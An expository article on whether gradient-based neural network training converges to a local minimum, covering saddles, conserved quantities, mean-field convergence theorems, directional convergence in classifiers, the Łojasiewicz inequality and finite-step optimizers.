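# Does gradient training reach a local minimum? What is proved, what is assumed, and why the difference matters

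## Critical points, saddles and what convergence means

A neural network's output depends on its input and on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Many theoretical analyses of trained networks assume that training has ended at a local minimum, a parameter setting whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby setting. This assumption removes awkward terms from many calculations, because at a smooth local minimum the first derivatives of the loss are zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction.

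Whether training ends at such a point depends on the network. Complete proofs exist for some simple networks, but for many others the existing proofs assume part of the answer.

### The loss and two ways of descending it

Write θ for all the parameters together and G(θ, x) for the network's output on input x. The training loss is an average over the n examples in the training sample:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(G(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

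Here ℓ measures the gap between the output and the label yᵢ, for instance as half the squared difference. The population loss averages ℓ over the distribution the data come from, rather than over the sample. If the labels follow a fixed rule y = f(x), then f is the target function, which the network has to reproduce.

The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the opposite direction, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ), with a step size η. Most large-scale training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. Theorists often study the limit as η goes to zero, where gradient descent becomes gradient flow, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that this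 equation has exactly one solution for all time from any starting point if the loss is bounded below and its gradient does not change too abruptly. Networks with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied inside each layer) meet these conditions under the usual losses.

### Critical points and curvature

A critical point is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started exactly there never moves. A critical point may be a local minimum, a local maximum, or a saddle, which has lower loss arbitrarily close by in some directions and higher loss in others. A local minimum is called spurious if its loss is above the lowest achievable value.

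The first step in classifying a critical point is to examine the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, the loss decreases along the corresponding direction. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues call such a critical point a strict saddle in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). Their definition also includes local maxima, as *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) notes in a footnote.

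If the Hessian at a critical point has a zero eigenvalue and no negative ones, it doesn't determine whether the point is a minimum. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) gives the example x⁴/4, which has a minimum at x = 0 even though its second derivative is zero there. The function x² − y⁴ also has a critical point at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, but it decreases along the y axis in both directions. The origin is therefore a non-strict saddle, meaning a saddle where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

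Ordinary networks can have non-strict saddles. In a linear network, one without activation functions, the layers multiply together, and *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that with more than two layers the all-zero setting is a non-strict saddle. For example, with three layers of one weight each, the loss can be (uvw − 1)²/2, and every second derivative is zero at the origin. But along u = v = w = t, the loss is 1/2 − t³ + t⁶/2, which falls as t increases from zero.

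Opinion about which critical points matter has shifted. In the 1980s and 1990s, the common worry was that training would get stuck in a spurious local minimum, though some early results already suggested otherwise. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a linear network with one hidden layer has saddles but no spurious minima. In 1995, Saad and Solla described long plateaus during which a network's hidden units all computed similar functions, which later work traced to saddles. Saddles became the main worry after Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that they vastly outnumber local minima in high dimensions and that the plateaus around them look like minima in the loss curve. They relied on a calculation for random functions of many variables, where a critical point with high loss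 almost always has some negative eigenvalues. They then located critical points of a small network trained on shrunken images and found the same pattern, with a larger share of negative eigenvalues at higher loss. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, objected that the local-minimum and saddle views both assume the weights come to rest around some point.

### A network with two parameters

Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and no activation function. It multiplies its input by u and then by v. Let the target function be f(x) = x and let the inputs have mean square 1. With half the squared error as ℓ, the population loss is

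L(u, v) = (uv − 1)²/2

Wendin and Altafini work through this example with a general constant in place of 1. The gradient has components (uv − 1)v and (uv − 1)u, which are both zero exactly when uv = 1 or u = v = 0. So the critical points are the origin, where the loss is 1/2, and the two branches of the curve uv = 1, where the loss is zero. Every point on the curve is a global minimum, and the example has no spurious local minima.

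The Hessian has rows (v², 2uv − 1) and (2uv − 1, u²). At the origin the rows are (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the eigenvalues are −1 in the direction (1, 1) and +1 in the direction (1, −1), so the origin is a strict saddle. On the curve uv = 1 the eigenvalues are u² + v² and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change, so none of the minima is isolated.

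Gradient flow on this loss reads

du/dt = (1 − uv)v,  dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

Multiply the left equation by 2u and the right one by 2v. Both right-hand sides become 2uv(1 − uv), so u² and v² change at the same rate and their difference h = u² − v² stays constant. Each trajectory keeps to the curve on which it started. (Finite steps break this rule: *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) shows h drifting under gradient descent in this very example.)

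Because h is conserved and is zero at the origin, a trajectory that approaches the origin must have h = 0 from the beginning, which confines it to one of the lines u = v and u = −v. On u = v the equation reduces to du/dt = u(1 − u²), and any nonzero start moves to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). On u = −v it reduces to du/dt = −u(1 + u²), and u shrinks to zero. Only starts on the line u = −v therefore reach the saddle. A line has no area, so a start drawn at random from any probability density misses it with probability one. General losses have no such conserved quantity, and the proof for them uses the stable manifold theorem, which describes the starting points a saddle can attract.

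From all the remaining starts, the parameters converge to a point with zero loss. The loss obeys dL/dt = −2(u² + v²)L, a computation that *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) uses as a warm-up for larger networks. Since u² + v² is never smaller than |h|, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2|h|t) whenever h is not zero. The parameters cannot escape to infinity along the trough, because (u² + v²)² = h² + 4(uv)² and uv stays bounded as the loss never rises. The speed of the trajectory is √(2L) · √(u² + v²), which decays exponentially, so the total distance travelled is finite and the parameters approach a single point, where u² = (h + √(h² + 4))/2. For example, a start at (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49).

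### The claims inside "training converges to a local minimum"

For the two-parameter network the sentence is true of almost every start. It took several separate arguments to get there, however, and in larger networks any of them can fail while the others hold. The full set of claims that people tend to have in mind is this:

- The parameters stay bounded.
- The loss value levels off.
- The gradient tends to zero.
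- The parameters approach one point.
- That point is not a saddle.
- Its loss is low.
- All this happens in usable time.

Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so the loss never rises. If the loss is also bounded below, it converges to a limit, and the gradient must become arbitrarily small at some arbitrarily late times. Proving that the gradient tends to zero also requires some limit on how quickly it can change.

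The parameters may not converge even when the loss levels off. For a single weight w with loss e^(−w), gradient flow from w = 0 has the exact solution w = log(1 + t), so the loss is 1/(1 + t). At time 1,000 the loss is about 0.001 and w is about 6.9. At time 1,000,000 the loss is about one millionth and w has doubled to about 13.8. On a plot the loss looks flat between these times, and the gradient does tend to zero, but the weight never converges because e^(−w) has no critical point.

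Ordinary classification behaves the same way. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss or a similar one on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that the loss falls like 1/t while the weights grow like log t. The direction of the weight vector, which determines the boundary, does converge, but very slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t for almost every data set.

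The squared loss can have the same problem in nonlinear networks, although in linear regression it always has a finite minimum. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) study polynomial target functions of degree two or more and networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. They prove that, for a large enough network and data set, the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero but never equals it.

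The target x² shows why. If ψ is the activation function and b a point where its second derivative is not zero, the combination [ψ(b + εx) + ψ(b − εx) − 2ψ(b)] / (ε²ψ″(b)) approaches x² as ε shrinks, but its output weights grow like 1/ε². Any gradient flow that starts with low enough loss then diverges to infinity. Kranz and colleagues also trained such networks with standard noisy optimizers and saw the parameters grow as the loss fell, although their proof covers only gradient flow. The result does not hold for the piecewise linear activation ReLU, max(0, x), and a penalty on the size of the weights restores a minimum.

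Kranz and colleagues left open whether the direction of the parameters converges in such cases. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (2026) has since proved that it does, for continuously differentiable losses built from well-behaved operations such as arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms.

On some smooth losses, gradient flow stays bounded but never converges to a single point. It spirals forever towards a circle of critical points while the gradient tends to zero. The Łojasiewicz inequality, a lower bound on the size of the gradient near a critical point, rules this out for analytic losses.

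Lipton trained a convolutional network with 819,557 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The error reached 0.000 by epoch 100, but the weights kept moving. Lipton concluded that they had not reached critical points. The distances he reports support only the weaker claim that the weights had not settled, since they could also have been drifting along a trough like uv = 1. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports numerical evidence from much larger networks that the gradient does not vanish when the loss stabilizes.

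Parameters that converge to a single point may not converge to a local minimum. In the two-parameter example, a run that starts on u = −v satisfies every convergence claim but ends at the saddle, where the loss is 1/2. A local minimum may also be spurious, meaning that its loss is above the global minimum, so proving that the loss is low requires a separate argument.

How long the flow takes to leave a saddle is a separate question from whether it leaves. If the two-parameter network starts at u = v = 0.001, u grows like eᵗ near the origin, so the flow leaves the saddle after about 7 units of time. The three-layer network takes about 1,000 units from u = v = w = 0.001, because near the origin u grows at a rate of about u² instead of u.

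 That is, each weight there follows du/dt ≈ u², where the two-layer network has du/dt ≈ u.

Training can also be slow when it passes near many strict saddles in a row. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a smooth loss in d dimensions on which gradient descent passes close to d saddles before it reaches a minimum. Each escape takes a constant factor longer than the one before, so the total number of steps grows exponentially with d, even from a start drawn uniformly from a cube. Adding small random perturbations makes the number of steps polynomial in d. The result rules out a general guarantee of speed for plain gradient descent, but because the loss is artificial, it doesn't show how often training real networks is this slow.

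### Conditional and unconditional theorems

A conditional theorem has the form "if training converges, its limit has property X". An unconditional theorem also proves convergence, from assumptions about the network, the data and the starting point that one can check before training.

Lee and colleagues state in their abstract that gradient descent from a random start almost surely converges to a local minimizer. But their theorem assumes that all saddles are strict, that there are at most countably many of them, that the step size is small enough, and that the sequence of parameters has a limit. They remark that their result on avoiding saddles is trivially true when no limit exists.

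The loss log(1 + e^(−w)) shows why the last assumption is needed. It meets all the other conditions and has no critical points, so it has no saddles and no local minimizers. Gradient descent sends w to infinity. The theorem still holds because its last assumption excludes this case, but the sentence in the abstract, read without that assumption, is false here. Du and colleagues state the assumption explicitly when they restate the theorem, and explain that it excludes parameters that run to infinity.

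Lee and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which the limit exists. The first requires that the critical points are isolated and that the region where the loss is at or below any given value is closed and bounded. They expect most machine learning problems to meet these conditions. The two-parameter network meets neither, because its minima form a continuous curve that stretches to infinity at zero loss. The second set requires that the parameters stay bounded and that the loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, but boundedness must be shown case by case.

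*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves a similar conditional result for networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. If the gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimizer, under conditions on the network and its initialization. This paper's abstract, too, omits the assumption that the flow converges.

*Learning deep linear neural networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient flow on linear networks of any depth with the squared loss converges to a critical point, assuming only that the training inputs span the whole input space. The proof first shows that the weights stay bounded. It uses conserved differences between neighbouring layers, the matrix version of u² − v², to bound the size of each layer in terms of the size of the layers' product, as the identity for (u² + v²)² did above. Convergence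 then follows from the Łojasiewicz argument.

With two layers, Bah and colleagues also prove that almost every starting point leads to a global minimum. With more layers, they prove only that the product of the layers converges to the best matrix of some rank, possibly a lower rank than the network could achieve. This guarantee is weaker because deep networks have non-strict saddles. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves boundedness and convergence to a critical point for a class of convolutional networks whose layers combine into a single filter. The bound again depends on the differences between the squared norms of successive layers.

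## Theorems that assume training converges

It is easier to prove where training ends if one assumes that it converges. At a limit, the network's errors stop changing, so the forces on its weights come from a fixed function, and a theorist can often show that assuming a bad limit leads to a contradiction. For wide two-layer networks, the assumption that a limit exists is still unproved. A similar assumption for classifiers whose weights grow forever went unproved for about two years, until Ji and Telgarsky proved it for a broad class of networks.

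### The distribution of neurons

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron j has an output weight aⱼ and a vector of input weights wⱼ, and with ψ as the activation function the network computes

G(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

Swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, so only the distribution μ of the pairs (a, w) matters. In the mean-field limit m goes to infinity and μ can be any probability distribution, such as a Gaussian cloud. The factor 1/m keeps each neuron's contribution small while the neurons travel a real distance during training. (Under other scalings the weights of a very wide network hardly move, a regime called lazy training.)

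The output is linear in μ, so the squared loss is convex in μ. Training would meet no spurious minima if it could mix distributions, for example by replacing a tenth of the neurons with neurons of another kind. But gradient flow can only move neurons continuously, and it can stall at distributions that are far from optimal.

To see where it stalls, define

g(w) = average over the data of (G(x) − y) ψ(w · x)

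The product a·g(w) is the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small share of neurons with weights (a, w). Every neuron moves downhill on this product. With time scaled to cancel the factor 1/m, this means

da/dt = −g(w),  dw/dt = −a∇g(w)

At a critical distribution these velocities are zero for the neurons that are present. A global minimizer must satisfy the stronger condition that g(w) = 0 for every w, including values of w where there are no neurons. Otherwise, adding neurons there, with the right sign of a, would lower the loss. By convexity, this condition is also sufficient for a global minimum.

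For example, let the input be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the target function be f(x) = x and let ψ be tanh. If every neuron has a = w = 0, the output is zero, the loss is 1/2 and the weights do not change. But here g(w) = −tanh w is negative for all positive w. Now suppose one neuron in a thousand starts at a = 0, w = 1. The output weights of these neurons grow at a rate close to 1, their input weights grow too, and after 100 units of time the network outputs about a tenth of the target. After 5,000 units, less than 1% of the error remains.

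### Why a bad limit contradicts itself

Chizat and Bach turned this observation into a theorem. If the neurons start sufficiently spread out and their distribution converges, the limit is a global minimizer of the loss. Convergence is measured in Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that neurons must move to turn one distribution into another. For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, the neurons are sufficiently spread out if all output weights start at zero and the input weights cover the whole space. For neurons whose output scales by c² when all their weights scale by c, the starting points have to surround the origin, for instance by filling a sphere.

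For a bounded activation, the proof starts from the assumption that μ converges to a distribution that is not a global minimizer. Then g, computed at that limit, is nonzero somewhere. Suppose it is negative there; if it is positive, the same argument works with the sign of a reversed. Pick a small η > 0 and let K be the set of input weights with g(w) ≤ −η. If a neuron has w in K and a > 0, its output weight grows at a rate of at least η. Its input weights move against the gradient of g, and on the boundary of K that direction points inward, so the neuron never leaves. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, call a set that traps neurons this way an escape region.

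As training converges, the function g approaches its limit. From some time t₀ on, it is close enough that neurons in the region still grow at a rate of at least η/2 and still cannot leave. The spread-out start guarantees that a positive share p of the neurons is in the region at time t₀, because the flow deforms the initial distribution continuously and cannot open a hole in it in finite time. The average of a² over all neurons is then at least p(η(t − t₀)/2)², which grows without bound. But a distribution that converges in the Wasserstein distance has a bounded average of a², so the supposed limit cannot exist.

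The argument needs a value of η for which the gradient of g does not vanish on the boundary of K. Classical results guarantee one if g is smooth enough, but for networks this smoothness is hard to check, and Chizat and Bach partly assume it. They regard this condition as a technicality. The argument depends much more on the assumption that μ converges, which gives both the fixed set K and the bound on a².

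A finite network may have no neuron in the escape region. In one experiment, Chizat and Bach generated labels with a ReLU network of 4 neurons and trained other networks to match them. A network with 5 neurons failed, while networks with 10 and 100 succeeded. In 100 dimensions, with 20 neurons generating the labels, networks with only slightly more than 20 neurons succeeded.

The theorem does imply a result about finite networks. If the infinitely wide network has come within ε/2 of the lowest possible loss by time T, a wide enough finite network follows it closely up to T, with a loss at most ε/2 higher. Under gradient flow the finite network's loss never rises, so it stays within ε of the lowest possible loss after T. The result doesn't establish whether the finite network's parameters settle, or whether they would settle at a local minimum. It also doesn't give the width required, which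 Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, calls the key remaining challenge.

### GELU, SiLU and attention

The original theorem relied on activations that either are bounded or scale exactly, as ReLU does. GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations common in current models, meet neither condition, but they closely approximate ReLU when the input is large in magnitude. Petit and colleagues therefore build an escape region out of neurons with very large weights, where a and w both grow exponentially while their ratio stays between fixed bounds. The construction requires the inputs to have a probability density, so it does not directly cover the training loss on a finite sample.

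Networks with several outputs are harder to handle because the output weight a is then a vector, and its direction can turn as the neuron grows, which may carry the neuron out of the region. Petit and colleagues address this with a narrow tube that ties each output direction to a preferred setting of the input weights, with enough curvature around that setting to pull stray neurons back. The tube also works for finite samples, but it requires |g|² to have a local maximum with strictly negative curvature in every direction, for every distribution that is not a global minimizer. They assume this condition without proving it.

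The same tube covers a single softmax attention layer with infinitely many heads. Each head averages a sequence of input vectors, weighting them by scores that depend on a matrix A, and multiplies the average by a matrix V. Petit and colleagues train A directly, whereas standard transformers train two factors whose product is A. The gradients for those factors violate the growth conditions in the proof. The result also leaves out the residual connections, normalization and further layers of a real transformer.

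Their paper also repairs a step in the earlier proof. With a bounded activation, the gradient of g approaches zero as the input weights become large. The inward push on a distant part of the boundary of K can then be arbitrarily weak, and even a small difference between the current g and its limit might reverse it. The new proof adds a condition under which this difference also approaches zero as the weights grow, and verifies the condition for data with a continuous density that decays fast enough. All of these extensions still assume that a limit exists, as Petit and colleagues state explicitly.

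### Why the limit is hard to prove

A standard proof of convergence for a finite number of parameters has two steps. If the trajectory stays in a bounded region, LaSalle's invariance principle implies that it approaches the set of critical points. The Łojasiewicz inequality then implies that it converges to a single point in that set. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) follows this plan. Both steps are difficult to carry out for distributions of neurons.

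A bound on the average squared weight no longer confines the trajectory enough. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives an example of what can go wrong. In one dimension, let a share 1/n of the ReLU neurons have a = w = √n and let the others have a = w = 0. The average of a² + w² is 2 for every n, and the network always computes (1/n) · √n · max(0, √n x) = max(0, x). As n grows, the share of nonzero neurons shrinks to zero while their weights grow without bound. The distribution approaches one in which every neuron is at zero, and that network outputs zero for every x.

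A Łojasiewicz inequality is also missing. Chizat and Bach knew of versions for some functions of distributions, but of no general result that covers their loss. Wojtowytsch points out that the problem has many symmetries. Infinitely many distributions of ReLU neurons compute the same function, so a minimizer is never isolated and one cannot simply linearize the flow around it.

Wojtowytsch's own theorem replaces the assumption that the distribution of neurons converges with the weaker one that g, the forces on the neurons, converges. By compactness, g converges along some sequence of times, so the only open question is whether all such sequences give the same limit. The theorem shows that the loss tends to its lowest possible value if and only if g converges, and that the limit of g is then zero.

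The proof compares two rates of growth. The squared speed of the flow equals the rate at which the loss falls, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root-mean-square distance that the neurons travel up to time t is at most √(t · L₀), where L₀ is the initial loss. The average squared size of the weights can therefore grow at most linearly in t, and a finer estimate shows that it grows more slowly than t. If g converged to anything other than zero, some neurons would grow exponentially, which contradicts this bound.

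This version applies to true ReLU networks, which the original theorem did not cover because the derivative of a ReLU neuron jumps where its input weights vanish. Wojtowytsch avoids these points by starting every neuron with an output weight no larger than the norm of its input weights and bias, and the flow preserves this inequality. The theorem still requires the limiting g to satisfy a smoothness condition. Wojtowytsch verifies this condition for two-dimensional inputs but expects that it may fail in some cases from dimension eight upwards. More importantly, the theorem does not show that the limit of g is unique. If g keeps changing, the region of growth may move away before the neurons in it have grown enough to matter.

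Carrillo, Gvalani and Wu (2020), in *An invariance principle for gradient flows in the space of probability measures*, proved a version of LaSalle's principle for flows of distributions. Under suitable conditions, such a flow approaches the set of critical distributions. According to Petit and colleagues, applying this result to neural networks remains an open problem. Even a successful application would not prove convergence to a minimizer, since the critical set contains many distributions that are not minimizers and the flow could drift along it forever.

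For deeper networks, the convergence assumption takes another form. In *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Pham (2021) prove global convergence for networks with two and three layers, and for any depth with a special correlated initialization. They need this initialization because, with four or more layers and independent random weights, common architectures degenerate in the mean-field limit, and all weights in a middle layer shift by the same amount. Their proofs do not require a convex loss, but they assume that the gradient updates of a certain layer converge uniformly. They also show that global convergence is impossible if this assumption fails, so it cannot be dropped, and proving it for a given network would be no easier than proving the conclusion.

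### Classifiers that converge in direction

A similar gap has closed in classification. The weights of Soudry and colleagues' linear classifiers converge only in direction, and the limiting direction has the largest margin, meaning the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest example. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied which direction training reaches in multi-layer linear networks. They found that fully connected layers lead to the same maximum-margin direction, while convolutional layers favor classifiers that use few frequencies.

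Both results assumed that the loss tends to zero and that the weights and the gradient with respect to the overall linear function each converge in direction. The argument about the margin depends on the weights converging in direction. Suppose the direction has nearly settled, and the network's output times the label is 10 on one example and 20 on another. With an exponential loss, the second example contributes about 22,000 times less to the gradient, and this ratio keeps growing as the weights do. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin matter, so the weights have to point along a combination of those examples' gradients, which is the first-order condition for a maximum of the margin. If the direction kept turning, different examples could dominate at different times and the argument would fail.

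Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the direction of the weights converges under gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss. Their theorem requires a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This allows ReLU, max-pooling, linear and convolutional layers but excludes skip connections and most bias terms. The network must also meet a technical regularity condition, which common architectures satisfy. Homogeneity alone is not enough, because Lyu and Li had already built a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction never converges.

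The remaining requirement is that the average training loss at some point falls below 1/n for the exponential loss, or (log 2)/n for the logistic loss, where n is the number of training examples. The network classifies every training example correctly when the loss is below that threshold. One can check during training whether the loss has fallen that far, but no finite run can confirm that the weights will converge in direction. The theorem does not prove that training reaches the threshold, but it does not assume a particular width or initialization.

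The proof shows that the path traced by the weights on the unit sphere has finite length, so it cannot circle forever. To show this, Ji and Telgarsky developed a form of the Łojasiewicz inequality for functions whose minimum lies at infinity. They also prove that the gradients converge in direction if the network's gradients do not change too abruptly, a condition that linear networks meet but ReLU networks do not.

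Even when the direction converges, it may not maximize the margin. Lyu and Li had shown that any limiting direction of a homogeneous network satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) shows that the limit does maximize the margin for fully connected linear networks, but need not even be a local maximum for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

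A network with two hidden ReLU neurons is enough to show why. The inputs are (12, 5) and (−12, 5), both with label 1. The first neuron starts with input weights (0, 1) and a positive output weight, and the second starts with input weights (0, −1). The second neuron outputs zero on both inputs, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. The first neuron's weights grow forever, but its input weights keep the same direction.

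We now rescale the weights so that their squares sum to 1. In the limit, the upward-pointing neuron holds all the weight, and the network outputs 5/2 on both inputs. We can raise the smaller output to about 5/2 + 3s/4 by moving a small share s of the squared weight to the idle neuron, pointing that neuron at (12, 5), and tilting the other slightly towards (−12, 5) to balance the outputs. The limit is therefore not a local maximum of the smaller output. If each neuron has half the squared weight and points at a different input, the network outputs 13/4 on both inputs. Slightly different starting weights lead to the same limit, so training from a random start can end there with positive probability.

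### What a conditional theorem leaves possible

Chizat and Bach prove that if an infinitely wide network meets their conditions and training converges from a spread-out start, the limiting distribution is a global minimizer. Their proof also shows that every distribution that is not a global minimizer has a neighbourhood that the flow must leave whenever it enters. The proof does not bound how long the flow stays there or rule out a later return.

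Drift to infinity remains possible, and in some common settings it is certain. One example is a network trained with the logistic loss on a finite sample that it can classify perfectly. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so no global minimizer exists. When the theorem's other conditions hold, any limit would have to be a global minimizer, so the distribution of neurons cannot converge as the theorem assumes.

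The same happens with some regression targets. Wojtowytsch notes that a ReLU network whose weights have a finite average square computes a function of bounded slope. No such network equals √|x|, which is infinitely steep at zero, although wide networks can approximate it as closely as desired. For such targets, the original theorem does not establish whether the loss approaches its lowest value. Wojtowytsch's version still applies, because the forces on the neurons can converge to zero while the neurons' weights grow without bound.

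The flow could also keep moving forever within a bounded region, with the loss levelling off above its lowest value. Chizat and Bach call this behaviour unexpected and in some sense adversarial, but they could not exclude it under assumptions they found interesting.

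## Proving that the parameters settle at a critical point

If the loss is smooth and the parameters stay bounded under gradient flow, they approach the set of critical points, but they may not converge to any single point in it.

### A loss on which gradient flow circles forever

In 1944 Curry described a surface that has height zero on a circle and, outside it, a spiral gully that winds around the circle infinitely many times. A path that follows the gully downhill comes close to every point of the circle again and again. Mahony (2004), in a talk titled *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, gives an explicit smooth example, the "Mexican hat", with the spiral on the inside. With r for the distance from the origin and φ for the angle, the loss is

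L(r, φ) = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − A(r) sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))],  A(r) = 4r⁴ / (4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴)

for r < 1, and zero for r ≥ 1. One gradient flow trajectory follows the curve φ = 1/(1 − r²). On this curve the sine is zero and the loss is simply e^(−φ). As r approaches 1 the angle grows without bound, so the trajectory goes around the circle infinitely often while the loss falls to zero. Each full turn divides the loss by e^(2π), or about 535.

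This motion would be hard to see in a loss curve. Near the circle the size of the gradient nearly equals the loss, so dL/dt ≈ −L², which gives L ≈ 1/t and φ ≈ log t. By time 1,000,000 the trajectory has made only about two turns, and each new turn takes about 535 times as long as the one before. The loss e^(−w) obeys the same equation, but there the weight grows like log t, while here the angle does and the parameters stay in the unit disc.

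### The Łojasiewicz argument

The speed of gradient flow equals ‖∇L‖, so the distance it travels is the integral of ‖∇L‖ over time. If this distance is finite, the parameters converge to a single point. The standard proof bounds it with the Łojasiewicz inequality: near a critical point with loss L*, there are constants C > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that

|L − L*|^α ≤ C‖∇L‖

The requirement that α be less than 1 is essential because it rules out the Mexican hat's spiral. There the gradient shrinks in proportion to L, so once L is small enough, the gradient is smaller than any fixed multiple of L^α.

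Now take any bounded trajectory. It has an accumulation point, which it approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times, and the loss falls to the value L* at that point. If the loss reaches L* in finite time, the flow has stopped. Otherwise, since dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², the chain rule gives

d/dt (L − L*)^(1−α) = −(1 − α)(L − L*)^(−α)‖∇L‖² ≤ −((1 − α)/C)‖∇L‖

The last step uses the inequality to replace one factor of ‖∇L‖ by (L − L*)^α/C, which cancels the negative power. Integrating from a time t₀ onwards gives

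distance travelled after t₀ ≤ C(L(t₀) − L*)^(1−α) / (1 − α)

This bound applies as long as the trajectory stays in the neighbourhood where the inequality holds. We can choose a late t₀ at which the trajectory is close to the accumulation point and the bound is smaller than the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. The trajectory therefore never leaves the neighbourhood, so its remaining path has finite length and it converges to the accumulation point. The gradient there must be zero, because otherwise the loss would keep falling at a steady rate.

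For the loss x⁴/4, the gradient has size |x|³, so the inequality holds with α = 3/4 and C = 4^(−3/4). It then bounds the distance the flow travels from x by |x|, which is the actual distance. For the two-parameter network with loss (uv − 1)²/2, α is 1/2 near the curve of minima.

The exponent α also determines the guaranteed rate of convergence. With α = 1/2, the distance to the limit shrinks exponentially. With a larger α, it shrinks at least as fast as t^(−(1−α)/(2α−1)), which is t^(−1/2) for x⁴/4. If α were 0.95, the guarantee would be t^(−1/18), and halving the bound would require training for about 262,000 times as long. The general theorem doesn't give the value of α for a particular network, so it doesn't imply that training settles in a practical amount of time.

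### Which losses satisfy the inequality

Łojasiewicz proved the inequality in 1965 for real analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. He used it to study the sets where such functions are zero. According to Mahony, Łojasiewicz only proved that gradient flow converges in 1984, in a paper written in French for a little-known Italian workshop. The Mexican hat has derivatives of every order but is not analytic, because an analytic function that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere.

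Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the squared training loss is analytic for any network built from tanh, the logistic function, softplus or GELU. In 1998 Kurdyka extended the inequality to definable functions. These are built from a fixed collection of operations, restricted so that every set of real numbers they describe is a finite union of points and intervals. The sine on the whole line is not definable because it has infinitely many separate zeros, and the Mexican hat is not definable because it oscillates infinitely often near the circle.

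Kurdyka's version replaces the power with an increasing function Φ, so the condition becomes Φ′(L − L*)‖∇L‖ ≥ 1. The same calculation bounds the remaining distance by Φ(L(t₀) − L*). This version covers some non-analytic functions, such as the ELU activation, which joins an exponential to a straight line.

Kranz and colleagues used these tools to prove that, under gradient flow on fully connected networks, either the parameters converge to one critical point, or their norm tends to infinity while the loss approaches one of finitely many values. The theorem requires definable activation, target and loss functions whose first derivatives don't change too abruptly, and it covers the training loss as well as many population losses. It rules out trajectories that circle endlessly in a bounded region and those that make ever longer excursions but keep coming back. *On the gradient conjecture at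 infinity* adds that the direction of the parameter vector turns by only a finite total angle in either case.

### Finite steps, momentum and Adam

Training takes finite steps, which can jump over features of the loss that a continuous path would have to follow. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005) extended the path-length argument to such steps. They assume that each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖∇L‖ times the step's length, and that the parameters stay put if the loss does not fall. Under these conditions, the parameters converge to a single point if they stay bounded and the loss is analytic. This holds even if the critical points are not isolated or their Hessians have zero eigenvalues.

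Gradient descent on the full training set meets the condition if the curvature along its path is at most M and the step size η is below 2/M. Each step then lowers the loss by at least (1 − ηM/2) · ‖∇L‖ · ‖step‖. With a fixed η, the limit is also a critical point, because the steps shrink to zero only if the gradient does. Absil and colleagues later corrected a separate proposition about behaviour near local minima, whose original version did not account for large steps that leave the neighbourhood of the minimum and land at a lower loss.

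Adam, a widely used optimizer, does not meet the condition. It keeps a running average m of each gradient component and a running average v of its square, both rescaled to correct for their starting at zero. At step n, it moves the corresponding parameter by −γₙ m/(ε + √v). Because m includes old gradients, a step can go uphill. Earlier proofs that Adam's parameters converge required strong forms of convexity or made how long m retains old gradients depend on the step size.

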